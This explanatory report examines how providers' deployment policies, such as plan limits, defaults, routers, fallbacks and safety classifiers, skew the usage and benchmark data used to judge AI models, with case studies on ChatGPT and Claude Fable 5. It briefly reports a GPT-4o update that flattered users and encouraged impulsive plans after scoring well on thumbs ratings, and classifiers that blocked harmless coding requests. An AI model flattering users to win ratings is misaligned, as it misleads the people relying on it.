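# How deployment policies distort the usage and preference data used to judge AI models

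## From a user's request to a data point: where policies enter the record

Usage and preference data are the records AI companies keep of what people ask their models, which model answers, and what people think of the answers. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use these records to judge their models. A model looks successful if many people choose it and rate it highly, and looks ready to be withdrawn if hardly anyone uses it.

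A provider's own rules shape the records before anyone reads them. A *deployment policy* is any rule a provider uses to decide who gets which model, how much they can use it, and for which requests. Such a rule can make a good model look unpopular because few people had access to it, or make a mediocre one look good because the provider sent the hard questions to another model.

### What providers record and what they decide with it

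The usage log records the request, the model the user picked, the answer, and whether the user then tried again, switched models, pressed thumbs up or thumbs down, or left. Sometimes the provider shows two answers side by side and records which one the user votes for. The provider also counts daily active users, the number of different people who use the product in a day.

OpenAI used several of these measures in a launch decision that went wrong. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a candidate model on a small number of users and compares thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, did well on that test. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the user signals. The update flattered people and encouraged their anger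 and impulsive plans, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Thumbs data had helped the update pass the test, and it had also been one of the rewards in training, the scores that training pushes a model to raise. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, not the thumbs data alone.

User behaviour also influences the *router*, the component that decides which model answers each request. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card from August 2025, the company trained its router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. OpenAI also changes defaults based on similar evidence. Its *Model Release Notes* say that it cut one model's standard thinking time in January 2026 after observing that users prefer faster responses. A month earlier, it had removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. An unnamed source told WIRED that the router had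 reduced the number of daily active users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI said that these users preferred the standard chat.

Deployment policies also determine when a model is retired. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 and users protested, its chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the model back for Plus subscribers and said the company "will watch usage to determine how long to support it", as the software developer Simon Willison recorded on his blog. Five months later OpenAI (2026) announced the final withdrawal, giving as one reason that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

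### A thousand requests on their way to the log

Suppose users make 1,000 requests for one particular model, here called the main model, and that 700 are easy and 300 hard. If the main model would give a satisfactory answer to 90% of the easy requests and 30% of the hard ones, it would satisfy 720 requests in total, or 72%. All the figures in this example are invented.

Limiting a model to certain plans keeps some requests for it out of the usage log. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October 2026, GPT-6 Sol is available on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, while Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna. A free user who would have preferred Sol therefore leaves no request for it in the log. Defaults, by contrast, add requests from users who did not deliberately choose the model. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that users whose menu was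 set to "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on it.

The rate limit then stops 100 of the thousand requests, say 70 easy and 30 hard. OpenAI sets allowances for its Work and Codex products over five-hour and weekly windows, but an allowance does not correspond to a fixed number of messages, so an analyst cannot identify capped users from message counts alone. Many of the stopped requests still get an answer through a *fallback*, which hands the request to another model. For instance, subscribers to the $200 plan who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance continue on GPT-5.6 Thinking. Fallbacks can also skew the statistics of the model that receives the requests. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for a larger model and left it off the model menu, so its traffic from Plus and Pro users measured how often they had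 reached the larger model's limit.

The router sends 20% of the remaining 900 requests to a slower reasoning model. Of these 180 requests, 150 are hard and 30 are easy, because the router is designed to pick out hard requests. A real router can redirect a lot of traffic. According to Altman's figures, reported by The Decoder, GPT-5's router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. By late 2026, ChatGPT no longer raised the thinking level automatically on the Plus and Pro plans, though OpenAI says it can still switch for safety.

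Of the remaining 720 requests, 36 (5%) end in a *refusal*, a reply that declines the request. It can come from the model or from a filter in front of it. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards on biology and cybersecurity occasionally affect legitimate requests. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its safety classifiers flag them, and keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven. So the request may well be stored, but nobody has the answer the model would otherwise have given.

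The main model therefore answers 684 requests and satisfies the user in about 547 cases. The provider decides where to invite a rating, and the user decides whether to give one. About 14 answers, or 2%, get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating. If 7 of the 137 dissatisfied users and 7 of the 547 satisfied users do so, the approval rate is 50%.

| Stage | Requests left | Of these, hard | Share the main model satisfies |
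|---|---|---|---|
| Users ask for the main model | 1,000 | 300 | 72% |
| After the rate limit | 900 | 270 | 72% |
| After the router | 720 | 120 | 80% |
| After refusals | 684 | 114 | 80% |
| With a rating | 14 | about 5 | 50% |

Providers also exclude some logged conversations from training. By default, OpenAI leaves out data from business and API customers (developers who connect their own software to its models). It also leaves out new conversations from individuals who opt out. Anthropic excludes deleted and Incognito chats from future training. But if a user rates a response with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out. Rated conversations can therefore make up a larger share of the training data than of the traffic. Anthropic stores rated conversations for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity and does not combine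 them with the user's other chats. This protects privacy but makes it harder to check whether users who rate responses resemble those who don't.

### The statistical terms, on the same thousand requests

*Selection bias* is error caused by systematic differences between the recorded cases and the cases of interest. The funnel contains two instances, with opposite effects. The router removes hard requests, which raises the main model's score from 72% to 80%, and then raters' habits lower it to 50%. A larger sample would not fix this, because 1,400 ratings collected in the same way would still give an approval rate of 50%, with a narrower and more misleading margin of error.

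Whether voluntary ratings skew high or low has to be measured. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of research on recommender systems (programs that choose which films, songs or products to show a user), describes a study that compared ratings of randomly selected items with ratings of items users had picked themselves. When users chose what to rate, they tended to rate things they liked, and they were more likely to rate items that were particularly good or particularly bad. An average of voluntary film ratings may therefore be too high, whereas the 50% in the funnel is too low.

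*Censoring* means seeing only that a value is at least some amount. A user who reaches the cap after 40 requests wanted at least 40, but the log is the same whether they wanted 41 or 400.

*Confounding* occurs when a third factor affects both which model gets a request and how well the answer turns out. Suppose the reasoning model gives satisfactory answers to 90% of easy requests, the same as the main model, and to 60% of hard ones, twice the main model's rate. If it received 30 easy requests and 150 hard ones, it gave 27 plus 90 satisfactory answers, or 117 out of 180. That is 65%, against the main model's 80%. The better model ranks last in the log entirely because it received harder requests.

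The *propensity* of a request is the probability that the deployed policy sent it to a given model. The main model received 600 of the 700 easy requests, a propensity of 0.86, and 120 of the 300 hard ones, a propensity of 0.4. Methods that reweight a log start from these two numbers because they describe exactly how the policy skewed the sample. If the router had sent every hard request elsewhere, the propensity for hard requests would be zero, and no reweighting could recover how the main model handles them. Recommender researchers use the same idea. *Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery* (2020) describes earlier studies that estimate how likely a user was to see an item before rating it, and use that probability to adjust their estimates.

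### Four target quantities

Whether 80% is a wrong answer depends on the question. A *target quantity* is the exact number needed to make a decision. The analyst has to state it before looking at the data, since otherwise they tend to adopt whatever number is in the log as the target. "How well a model is doing" can mean at least four different quantities.

One is the model's quality on all requests, which is 72% in the example. A provider needs this figure when considering whether to make the model the default for everyone, because the router would then no longer keep hard requests away from it.

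Another measure is the model's quality on the requests it now receives, which is 80%. This is the right figure for checking whether last week's update broke something, provided the router and the limits stayed the same. The figure drops to 76% if refusals count as failures, and someone has to decide which refusals were correct.

A third quantity is the value of the whole deployed system, which can't be credited to any single model. Suppose the small fallback model satisfies 40 of the 100 requests that hit the limit. Together with 117 from the reasoning model and 547 from the main model, that makes 704 satisfied requests out of 1,000, or 70%. Compared with the main model answering everything, routing adds 45 satisfactory answers, the fallback removes 32 and refusals remove 29. A provider that wants to change its limits or its router needs this total, not a rating of one model.

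The last quantity is demand, the number of requests users would send to the model if every model were available to them without a cap. The log contains 1,000 requests for the main model and 720 that reached it, but neither number measures demand. Both exclude users without access and may include users steered to the model by a default. Companies usually cite demand when they retire a model. In May 2026, OpenAI scheduled o3 and GPT-4.5 for retirement as older models with limited usage, at a time when only paying users could reach them, and only through a settings page. Free choice might not have saved either model, but usage under those restrictions can't show whether it would have.

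### Why recommender research got there first

A film service records what people watch, and people can only watch what they find. If it never shows a user any jazz concerts, the log will contain no sign that the user likes jazz. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses nearly this example and calls the interaction log a censored view of preference. Recommender researchers call the problem *exposure bias*. Users see only some of the items, so a missing click need not mean dislike. The researchers met this problem early because their systems both choose what to show and learn from the clicks. A chatbot provider has much the same problem with models instead of films, except that the user normally sees only one answer. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) treats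 the recommendation of a single item as a special case because it reveals no preference between alternatives. The parallel is weaker for rate limits and refusals, because a film service does not cap viewings or refuse to play a film it offers.

### A bias and a loop

Each step in the funnel so far happened once. As long as the router's rule stays the same, so does the gap between 72% and 80%, and an analyst who knows the propensities can correct for it. In a *feedback loop*, a policy shapes data, and the data then shape the next policy or model. *Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery* describes exposure bias as feedback-loop bias studied in a single fixed round. *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems* (2021) also distinguishes static bias from dynamic bias, in which each new rating changes what the system shows next.

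Suppose the provider then retrains the router on the log. Because the main model fails most hard requests in the log, the new router sends the reasoning model 60 of the 120 hard requests that the main model still receives. Leaving refusals aside, the main model now gets 600 easy requests and 60 hard ones, and satisfies 558 of the 660. Its score rises from 80% to 85%, although the model hasn't changed and would still satisfy 72% of the full thousand requests. Users benefit because the reasoning model handles those 60 requests better, but the log is now worse evidence about the main model. Hard requests were 30% of what people asked and are now 9% of what the main model receives, so if the provider trains it on its own traffic, it will have fewer examples of the requests it handles worst. Stoecker and colleagues add that the same feedback loop further reduces coverage of underrepresented cases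 in training data, and makes the test too easy when it affects test data.

A method can stop a feedback loop and still leave an error behind. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) counts a recommender as resistant to exposure bias if what users saw does not affect its long-run ranking, but notes that this ranking may still be wrong for other reasons. Simulations of repeated retraining have also shown that success in one round does not guarantee success over many, yet few researchers check for this. Stoecker and colleagues cite a survey of work on popularity bias, the tendency of popular items to crowd out the rest, in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods on fixed data without updating the model.

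## Establishing which model produced the answer

The *selected model* is the one the user picked, and the *served model* is the one that produced the answer. Fallbacks and routers can make the two differ, so the first thing to check in a log is whether it records the served model or only the selected one. If it records only the selected model, every answer from a substitute counts for or against the selected model.

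Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a well-documented case of one model answering requests sent to another. Anthropic released the same trained model to a small group of vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, and to everyone else as Fable 5, with extra safety classifiers. These classifiers are separate AI systems that screen requests for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When one flagged a request, Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer it instead. Other companies have made similar switches, as OpenAI did when it sent some sensitive GPT-4o conversations to a different model, but many outside organisations tested Fable 5 and scored the answers from Opus 4.8 in different ways.

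### One flag, several kinds of record

A flag had different effects depending on where the request came from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the two models, explains that in the web, desktop and mobile apps, flagged requests went automatically to the latest Opus model, and the app told the user which model had answered. The API by default blocked the request and returned a refusal with a category for the reason. Developers could opt in to a fallback on Anthropic's servers, and the response then recorded the switch. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback was automatic, users could not turn it off, and the software emitted a "session event" each time.

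The switch was easy to miss in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the text of the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs for these events to learn which model had done a task. Anyone who had saved only the prompts and answers had a mixture of Fable and Opus answers, all labeled Fable 5.

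The API, by contrast, refused explicitly but gave no answer to score. Such a refusal can arrive as a technically successful call that contains no text, so a script that only counts errors will miss it.

The same biology question could therefore show up as an Opus answer with a notice, an Opus answer with an event stored elsewhere, or an empty reply. Fable 5 answered the question in none of these cases, but an analyst who pooled the three sources might conclude that it was worse at biology through the API than in the app.

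### Why a session average says little about a benchmark

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest. The 5% figure averages over all uses of the model, most of which have nothing to do with viruses or software exploits. Suppose that 3 sessions in 100 are about biology or hacking and that the classifiers flag all of them. The average is then 3%, but a biologist or anyone running a benchmark of biology questions would get the fallback nearly every time.

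The share of sessions with a fallback could also be higher or lower than the share of answers that came from Opus. A session with fifty requests counts as flagged even if only one triggers the classifier, which makes the fallback look more common than it is. But long sessions give the classifiers more chances to fire and contain more of the work, which could have the opposite effect.

On benchmarks the rates ranged from a few per cent to everything:

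| What was measured | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | under 5% | Anthropic |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests | about 8% of tasks | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, coding tasks on a command line | 20.9% of trials | Anthropic |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | about 35% of tasks | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
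| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | at least 38% of questions | calculated from Vals AI's scores |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions in Vals AI's tests | nearly 100% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |

Vals AI, a company that tests models on public and private benchmarks, ran Fable 5 on GPQA with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The Batch reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus's answers counted and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus therefore answered about 37.6% of the questions correctly, and the share sent to it was larger if it got any wrong. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists GPQA, Terminal-Bench 2.1, MMLU Pro and MMMU as the four benchmarks that the fallback mainly affected.

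The rate varies even among coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, where models fix problems in real software projects, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so the safeguards made almost no difference. On ProgramBench, where models rebuild a program from its compiled file, Anthropic published no Fable 5 score because its cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task.

### Scoring the model or scoring what users get

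Evaluators had to choose between what *Claude's Benchmark Problems* calls a "pure" evaluation, which tries to measure Fable 5 without help from Opus, and a "practical" one, which includes refusals and fallbacks. Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers and published a blended score of 64.9 on its index, which put Fable 5 in first place. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus's answers and one that counted refusals as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the overall Vals index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but moved it from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond.

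The 93.18% score describes what people get when they use Fable 5 in Anthropic's app, where Opus answers flagged questions. The 55.56% score applies to developers who call the API without a fallback and get no answer to those questions. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, which is what a researcher comparing models' abilities would need.

The obvious way to measure the model alone is to keep only the tasks it answered itself. Agents' Last Exam compared models on these "untouched" tasks as well as on the full set. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the untouched tasks, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The other models have to be scored on the same tasks, because otherwise Fable 5 would gain an advantage whenever the classifiers removed difficult ones. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of task that the classifiers let through.

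Anthropic could measure the model on everything because it had Mythos 5, which independent testers could not access. For each test in the system card, Anthropic chose between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and clearly labelled the result. The summary table has only a Mythos score for BrowseComp, a test of web research, and only a Fable score for GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. A customer who reads the Mythos score as a forecast for Fable will expect too much wherever the classifiers fire often.

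The comparison became easier with the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic listed both in one benchmark table in September and explained their 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench in a footnote, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* by the software blogger paddo (2026). Because the two models share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), paddo treats the gap as the performance lost to the safeguards.

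Some scores were never published because Anthropic required all prompts and answers for these models to be stored for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

### The same name after the July relaunch

Anthropic suspended access to both models soon after launch and brought Fable 5 back in July. Users complained that it had become less intelligent. paddo says that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* also points to a new cybersecurity classifier, which flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

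Mercor, which runs benchmarks of professional work, tested the model before its June launch and again after its return. Mercor's software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, has two parts. In Integration, a model must build and connect systems, and in Observability, it must find faults using the kind of data that running systems produce. APEX-Agents covers professional services.

| Benchmark | June | After the relaunch |
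|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| Integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Observability | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives the June score a margin of error of ±6.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall of nearly 11 points. The score also fell most where a stricter cybersecurity classifier would be expected to lower it, because looking for a fault in a system can resemble looking for a way to attack it.

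Mercor writes that the relaunched model "seems to struggle with diagnosis, as opposed to construction". That describes the product reasonably well, but it is misleading about the model if the weights stayed the same. In June, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 26 points on Observability, and it lost 19 of those points after the relaunch. If Opus does about as well on the tasks diverted to it as on Observability as a whole, then it was handling roughly three-quarters of the Observability tasks. If the log listed only "Fable 5" for all of them, the drop would look like a decline in Fable 5's own debugging ability.

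The benchmark BridgeBench recorded a much larger fall, from 86.2 to 25.9. Published accounts disagree on whether it scored fallbacks as zero or graded Opus's answers. Suppose Fable 5 still scored 86.2 on the tasks it answered itself. If fallbacks scored zero, about 70% of the tasks must have been diverted. If Opus's answers counted, the share must have been higher, and Opus could have averaged at most 25.9 on those tasks. That would be surprisingly low for a model that scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, where Fable 5 scored 65.5% in June. The zero rule therefore seems more likely, but confirming it would require the results for each task.

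Meanwhile, Fable 5's results stayed roughly flat in Arena, where people vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. That fits the model being unchanged and voters seldom asking about anything the new classifier flagged, although refusals can affect votes too. The change would have been missed by anyone watching only the votes, while BridgeBench alone might have led people to think that Anthropic had made the model itself much worse.

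### A change that left no label

In all these cases, somebody could in principle find out which answers came from Opus. But for the first two days after launch, users had no way to tell when one of Fable 5's safeguards had affected an answer. This safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. It altered Fable 5's own capabilities while the model was running, without telling the user, instead of passing the request to Opus.

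Anthropic explained that it was worried about speeding up AI development overall, and especially about helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that by using classifiers, it would avoid helping the companies most willing to break those terms. On 11 June it revised the system card to describe a new version of the safeguard, which, like the other new classifiers, sends flagged requests to an Opus model.

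Under the first version, a log of the selected and served models would have listed Fable 5 for both, so it would have needed another field to record that the model had been weakened. An analyst could not have reliably identified the altered answers by reading them either. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, and a reasoning failure looks much the same whether a safeguard caused it or the model was bad at the task.

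An analyst also can't correct the average afterwards. Suppose a log shows that Fable 5 succeeded on 80% of requests about training language models. The safeguard could have altered 10% of the answers, with 35% of those and 85% of the rest succeeding. It could have altered half of them, with 75% of those and 85% of the rest succeeding. Or it could have altered none, in which case the model's true score was 80%. All three cases would produce the same log, and collecting more data wouldn't distinguish them.

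Discarding suspicious answers makes the problem worse because it also removes the model's ordinary mistakes, which inflates its score. If the provider stored the classifier's decisions, it could add the missing labels later. An outside evaluator has no such record, so it has to treat every odd result in the affected subject area as possibly caused by the safeguard.

### What each record needs

A log needs at least five fields before anyone can use it to judge a model:

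| Field | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Selected model | Shows what the user wanted, which matters for measuring demand |
| Served model | Shows which model gets the credit or blame |
| Reason for the switch | Separates a safety flag from a rate limit or a router's choice |
| Version of the model and of the classifiers | Separates a change in the model from a change in the rules around it |
| Effort setting | Shows how much computation the user allowed the model to spend |

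These fields have to describe each answer rather than each session, because one session could contain the work of two models. When a classifier fired during a Terminal-Bench trial, for example, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Altered answers like those in the first two days also need a label, which fits naturally in the field for the reason.

The version field has to cover the classifiers because they can change independently of the model. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test of how often Fable 5's classifier blocked harmless academic questions, warns that its rates are a snapshot, since Anthropic could retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model. If the provider doesn't publish a version number for the classifier, the date is the best substitute, and for Fable 5 it would at least separate answers given in June from those given in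 July.

Sound results can look contradictory when reports omit the effort setting. Anthropic reported 84.3% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at high effort, while Vals AI reported 80.52% at maximum effort. Both scores included fallbacks to Opus 4.8. The difference may come from the effort setting, the software that ran the tests or something else, but without a record of the settings, readers wouldn't know where to start looking for the cause.

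### Calculating a mixed score

With the served model recorded, an analyst can take a blended score apart. If *f* is the share of tasks that went to the fallback model, then:

**mixed score = *f* × fallback model's score + (1 − *f*) × main model's score**

Each model's score has to come from the tasks it answered. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench results show the problem with combining two models' answers in one score. On the whole benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% and Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with safeguards lifted, scored 88%. Fable 5 fell back to Opus on 20.9% of trials, so these figures predict a combined score of 86.9%, but Fable 5 scored 84.3%. If Fable 5 succeeded on 88% of the trials it finished alone, then only about 70% of the diverted trials succeeded, well below Opus's overall 82.7%. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus may have done worse because it took over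 work that another model had begun. Some of the gap may also be chance, because the benchmark has only 89 tasks.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) provides enough detail to do the calculation properly. Vals ran the September successor with two fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench, 23 of 267 tasks involved a fallback, so *f* is 8.6%. The score was 85.02% (227 successes) with those tasks counted normally and 79.03% (211 successes) with all of them counted as failures. The difference means that 16 of the 23 tasks with a fallback succeeded, or 69.6%. Fable 5.1 solved 211 of the 244 tasks it handled alone, or 86.5%. The formula then gives 0.086 × 69.6 + 0.914 × 86.5, which matches the published 85%.

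On SRE Bench, the fallback was involved in 195 of the 262 tasks (74%), and the score fell from 22.90% to 10.69% when those tasks counted as failures by Fable 5.1. These scores imply that 32 of the 195 tasks with a fallback succeeded (16%), compared with 28 of the 67 that Fable 5.1 handled alone (42%). The headline score of 22.90% therefore mostly reflects tasks in which another model took part. Only the 42% figure describes Fable 5.1 working by itself, but it covers just a quarter of the tasks, and the classifiers determined which tasks those were.

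Readers can also use the formula to check whether published figures are consistent. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered alone and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8, with a combined rate of 22.0%. The published fallback rate of 35% would give a combined rate of 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of the tasks were diverted, so the 35% and the scores probably come from different sets of tasks.

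## Reading a usage share when the provider sets the menu

Once a log records which model produced each answer, an analyst can calculate each model's *usage share*, the fraction of users or requests that it accounts for. Providers quote usage shares when they retire models, but a small share does not necessarily mean that few people want the model. The provider also influences usage by deciding which plans include a model, which model opens first, where the others appear in the settings, and how much use of each a subscription includes.

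### Three probabilities behind one share

For a model that users have to select themselves, the share of users who select it is a product:

**usage share = P(has access) × P(considers it, given access) × P(chooses it, once considered)**

Users have access to a model if their plan includes it. They consider it if they know it is there and weigh it against another model. Only the probability that they then choose it reflects preference, and that probability also depends on price and waiting time.

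If 5% of users have access to a model, 20% of those consider it, and half of those choose it, its usage share is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If every user had access and considered it, the same model could have a share of 50%. A model that every user considered and 199 in 200 turned down would also have a share of 0.5%.

A default model also collects everyone who never opens the menu. If *m* is the fraction of users who compare the options, then:

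**default's share = (1 − *m*) + *m* × P(chooses the default after comparing)**

If everyone has access to two models, 10% of users compare them and split evenly, and the rest stay with the default, then the default gets 95% of users and the other model gets 5%. That is a ratio of 19 to 1 in the usage log, even though the users who compared the models had no favourite as a group.

ChatGPT shows all these effects. Its plans restrict access, so free users can't select GPT-6 Sol, and its menus and prompts affect whether people consider a model. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025, subscribers had to find it under "more models". In November 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's coding product Codex began offering users a switch to GPT-5-Codex-Mini when they had used 90% of a five-hour allowance. Far more people will consider a model offered to them at that point than one in a submenu.

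Usage depends on both the subscription fee, which restricts access, and the plan's allowance, which some models use up faster than others. GPT-5-Codex-Mini gave subscribers up to four times as much use as the larger model, so a programmer could prefer the larger model's answers and still choose the mini.

A model's usage share can also combine several of these routes. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) lists three ways users could end up with GPT-5.2 Instant: they selected it, the router classified their question as needing no reasoning, or they had used up their allowance for heavier models. Only the first is a choice of that model. Retiring one model can also give another model users who did not select it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4.

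Dividing a model's usage by the number of people who had access to it removes the first probability from the formula, but it doesn't show what everyone else would have chosen. People who pay for a plan probably use the product more and know its models better, and some may have subscribed to get a particular model.

### How economists separate inertia from preference

*Inertia* is the tendency to stay with a current option even when another would suit better. Someone who has used the default for 200 days may like it or may never have opened the menu, and the usage log looks the same in both cases. To separate these cases, economists look for situations where people had to choose and had no earlier choice to keep, or where their earlier choice changed without any action on their part.

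New customers have no habit to keep, so if they choose very differently from existing customers on the same menu, habit probably explains part of the gap. The comparison fails if the two groups want different things. People who joined ChatGPT last month, for example, may ask easier questions than people who joined in 2023.

Forcing the same people to choose again avoids that problem. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), Benjamin Handel studied a large firm that one year made its employees choose a health plan from a new menu. In later years, it kept them in their existing plan unless they chose another. Prices then changed so that, for some employees, one plan was worse than another whatever happened to their health. Most of those already in the worse plan stayed. Handel estimated that the average employee would switch only if another plan was worth about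 $2,000 a year more.

The change of default is the closest parallel to what happened in ChatGPT. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began to enrol new employees automatically in its retirement savings plan, after previously requiring employees to sign up. Both groups were free to join or leave, and the plan's economic terms did not change. Among employees with 3 to 15 months at the company, 37% took part under the old rule and 86% under the new one.

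If the two groups of employees were alike, 37% wanted the plan enough to sign up and 14% disliked it enough to leave. The other 49% accepted whichever default the company set. Many people who were enrolled automatically also kept the default savings rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. An analyst who saw only one of the two participation rates would have thought either that the plan was hugely popular (86%) or that most employees didn't want it (37%).

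Inertia should be weaker with chatbot models than with health plans, because users can switch models in a few clicks and easily switch back, while the wrong health plan can last a year. But picking the wrong model for one question also does very little harm, so users have less reason to look at the menu, and The Decoder argues that most don't know that models with different abilities exist.

### August 2025: the router as a new default

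Before GPT-5, people who wanted a slower reasoning model in ChatGPT generally had to select one themselves. In August 2025, GPT-5's router began selecting the model automatically. According to Altman's earlier figures, daily use of reasoning models rose within days from under 1% to 7% of free users, and from 7% to 24% of Plus users. Willison (2025) commented that this revealed "quite how few people used the old model picker" to upgrade from GPT-4o.

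The change is too large and too fast to be a change in taste. Among Plus users, who had already paid for access, the share more than tripled when OpenAI changed who chose the model. Most of them had previously stayed on the default, so the earlier 7% can't have measured how many had questions that a reasoning model could help with, or how many would put up with one.

The remaining 76% of Plus users are harder to interpret than the 14% of employees who chose to leave the savings plan. Some of those users may not have rejected reasoning, because the router may have classified none of their questions that day as needing it.

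Altman's figures also count people, and one reasoning answer in a day is enough to count. Suppose that a user sends *n* messages a day and the router sends each to a reasoning model with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that the user counts is:

**1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ**

With ten messages a day, a *q* of 2.7% produces Altman's 24%. So nearly a quarter of Plus users could have used a reasoning model each day while more than 97% of their messages went to other models. At the same *q*, someone who sends two or three messages a day has a 5% to 8% chance of being counted as a reasoning user that day, close to the 7% for free users. Part of the gap between the plans may therefore come from Plus users sending more messages, rather than from a stronger preference for reasoning.

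Other things changed in the same week. Altman's update of 8 August, reproduced by Willison (2025), said that the automatic switcher had broken for part of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI was also adjusting how the router made decisions, planned to double Plus users' GPT-5 limits, and promised to make it easier to turn on thinking by hand. Some of the rise may have come from people trying a new model out of curiosity, or choosing reasoning themselves because the new menu made it easier. Separating these effects would require counting the reasoning answers that users selected separately from those that the router triggered.

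The episode doesn't show whether people liked the answers. Plus users who got a reasoning answer might have been delighted, mildly annoyed by the wait, or unaware that anything had changed, and all three groups raise the usage share equally. Their later behaviour would be more informative, such as how often they used the "Answer now" button that OpenAI added to cut the thinking short. But pressing the button would still be clearer evidence of impatience than of dislike for the answers, because people who press it haven't yet seen what the full reasoning would have produced.

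### December 2025: the default changes back

Four months later OpenAI removed the router for free and Go users, who then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. In a release note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI said the change was meant "to maximize choice". In the formula, access to reasoning stayed the same, but the chance that a user would consider it fell. Gizmodo presumed that users would have to select Thinking again on every visit. If so, even people who preferred it had to take a small extra step each time.

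The change was reportedly made because the router had reduced the number of daily active users. That reported drop is better evidence about preference than the August figures, because users choose for themselves whether to come back the next day. If the router did drive some of them away, those users liked the routed product less than the unrouted one.

But that is a preference between two packages, and the routed one combined more careful answers with longer waits, sometimes of several minutes. A fall in daily users could mean that people didn't value the better answers, which would be a reason to stop offering reasoning to free users. It could also mean that they valued the answers but wouldn't wait that long, which would be a reason to make reasoning faster. OpenAI seems to have left the second possibility open, since it said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology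 improved.

We don't know how large the fall was or how OpenAI measured it. A comparison between users randomly given the router and users without it would be strong evidence. A drop in the overall total between August and December would be much weaker, because competitors released models and habits changed over those months. The decision isn't conclusive evidence, because OpenAI also had money at stake. Reasoning answers cost more to produce, and Gizmodo thought OpenAI was counting on many free users not checking which model they had.

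Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, so they could serve as a comparison group. Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of free users who open ChatGPT on a given day rises from 40% to 42% after the change, while among Plus users it rises from 60% to 61%. Whatever raised the Plus share by one point probably raised the free share by one point too, so the other point can be attributed to removing the router. Economists call this a *difference-in-differences* estimate. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

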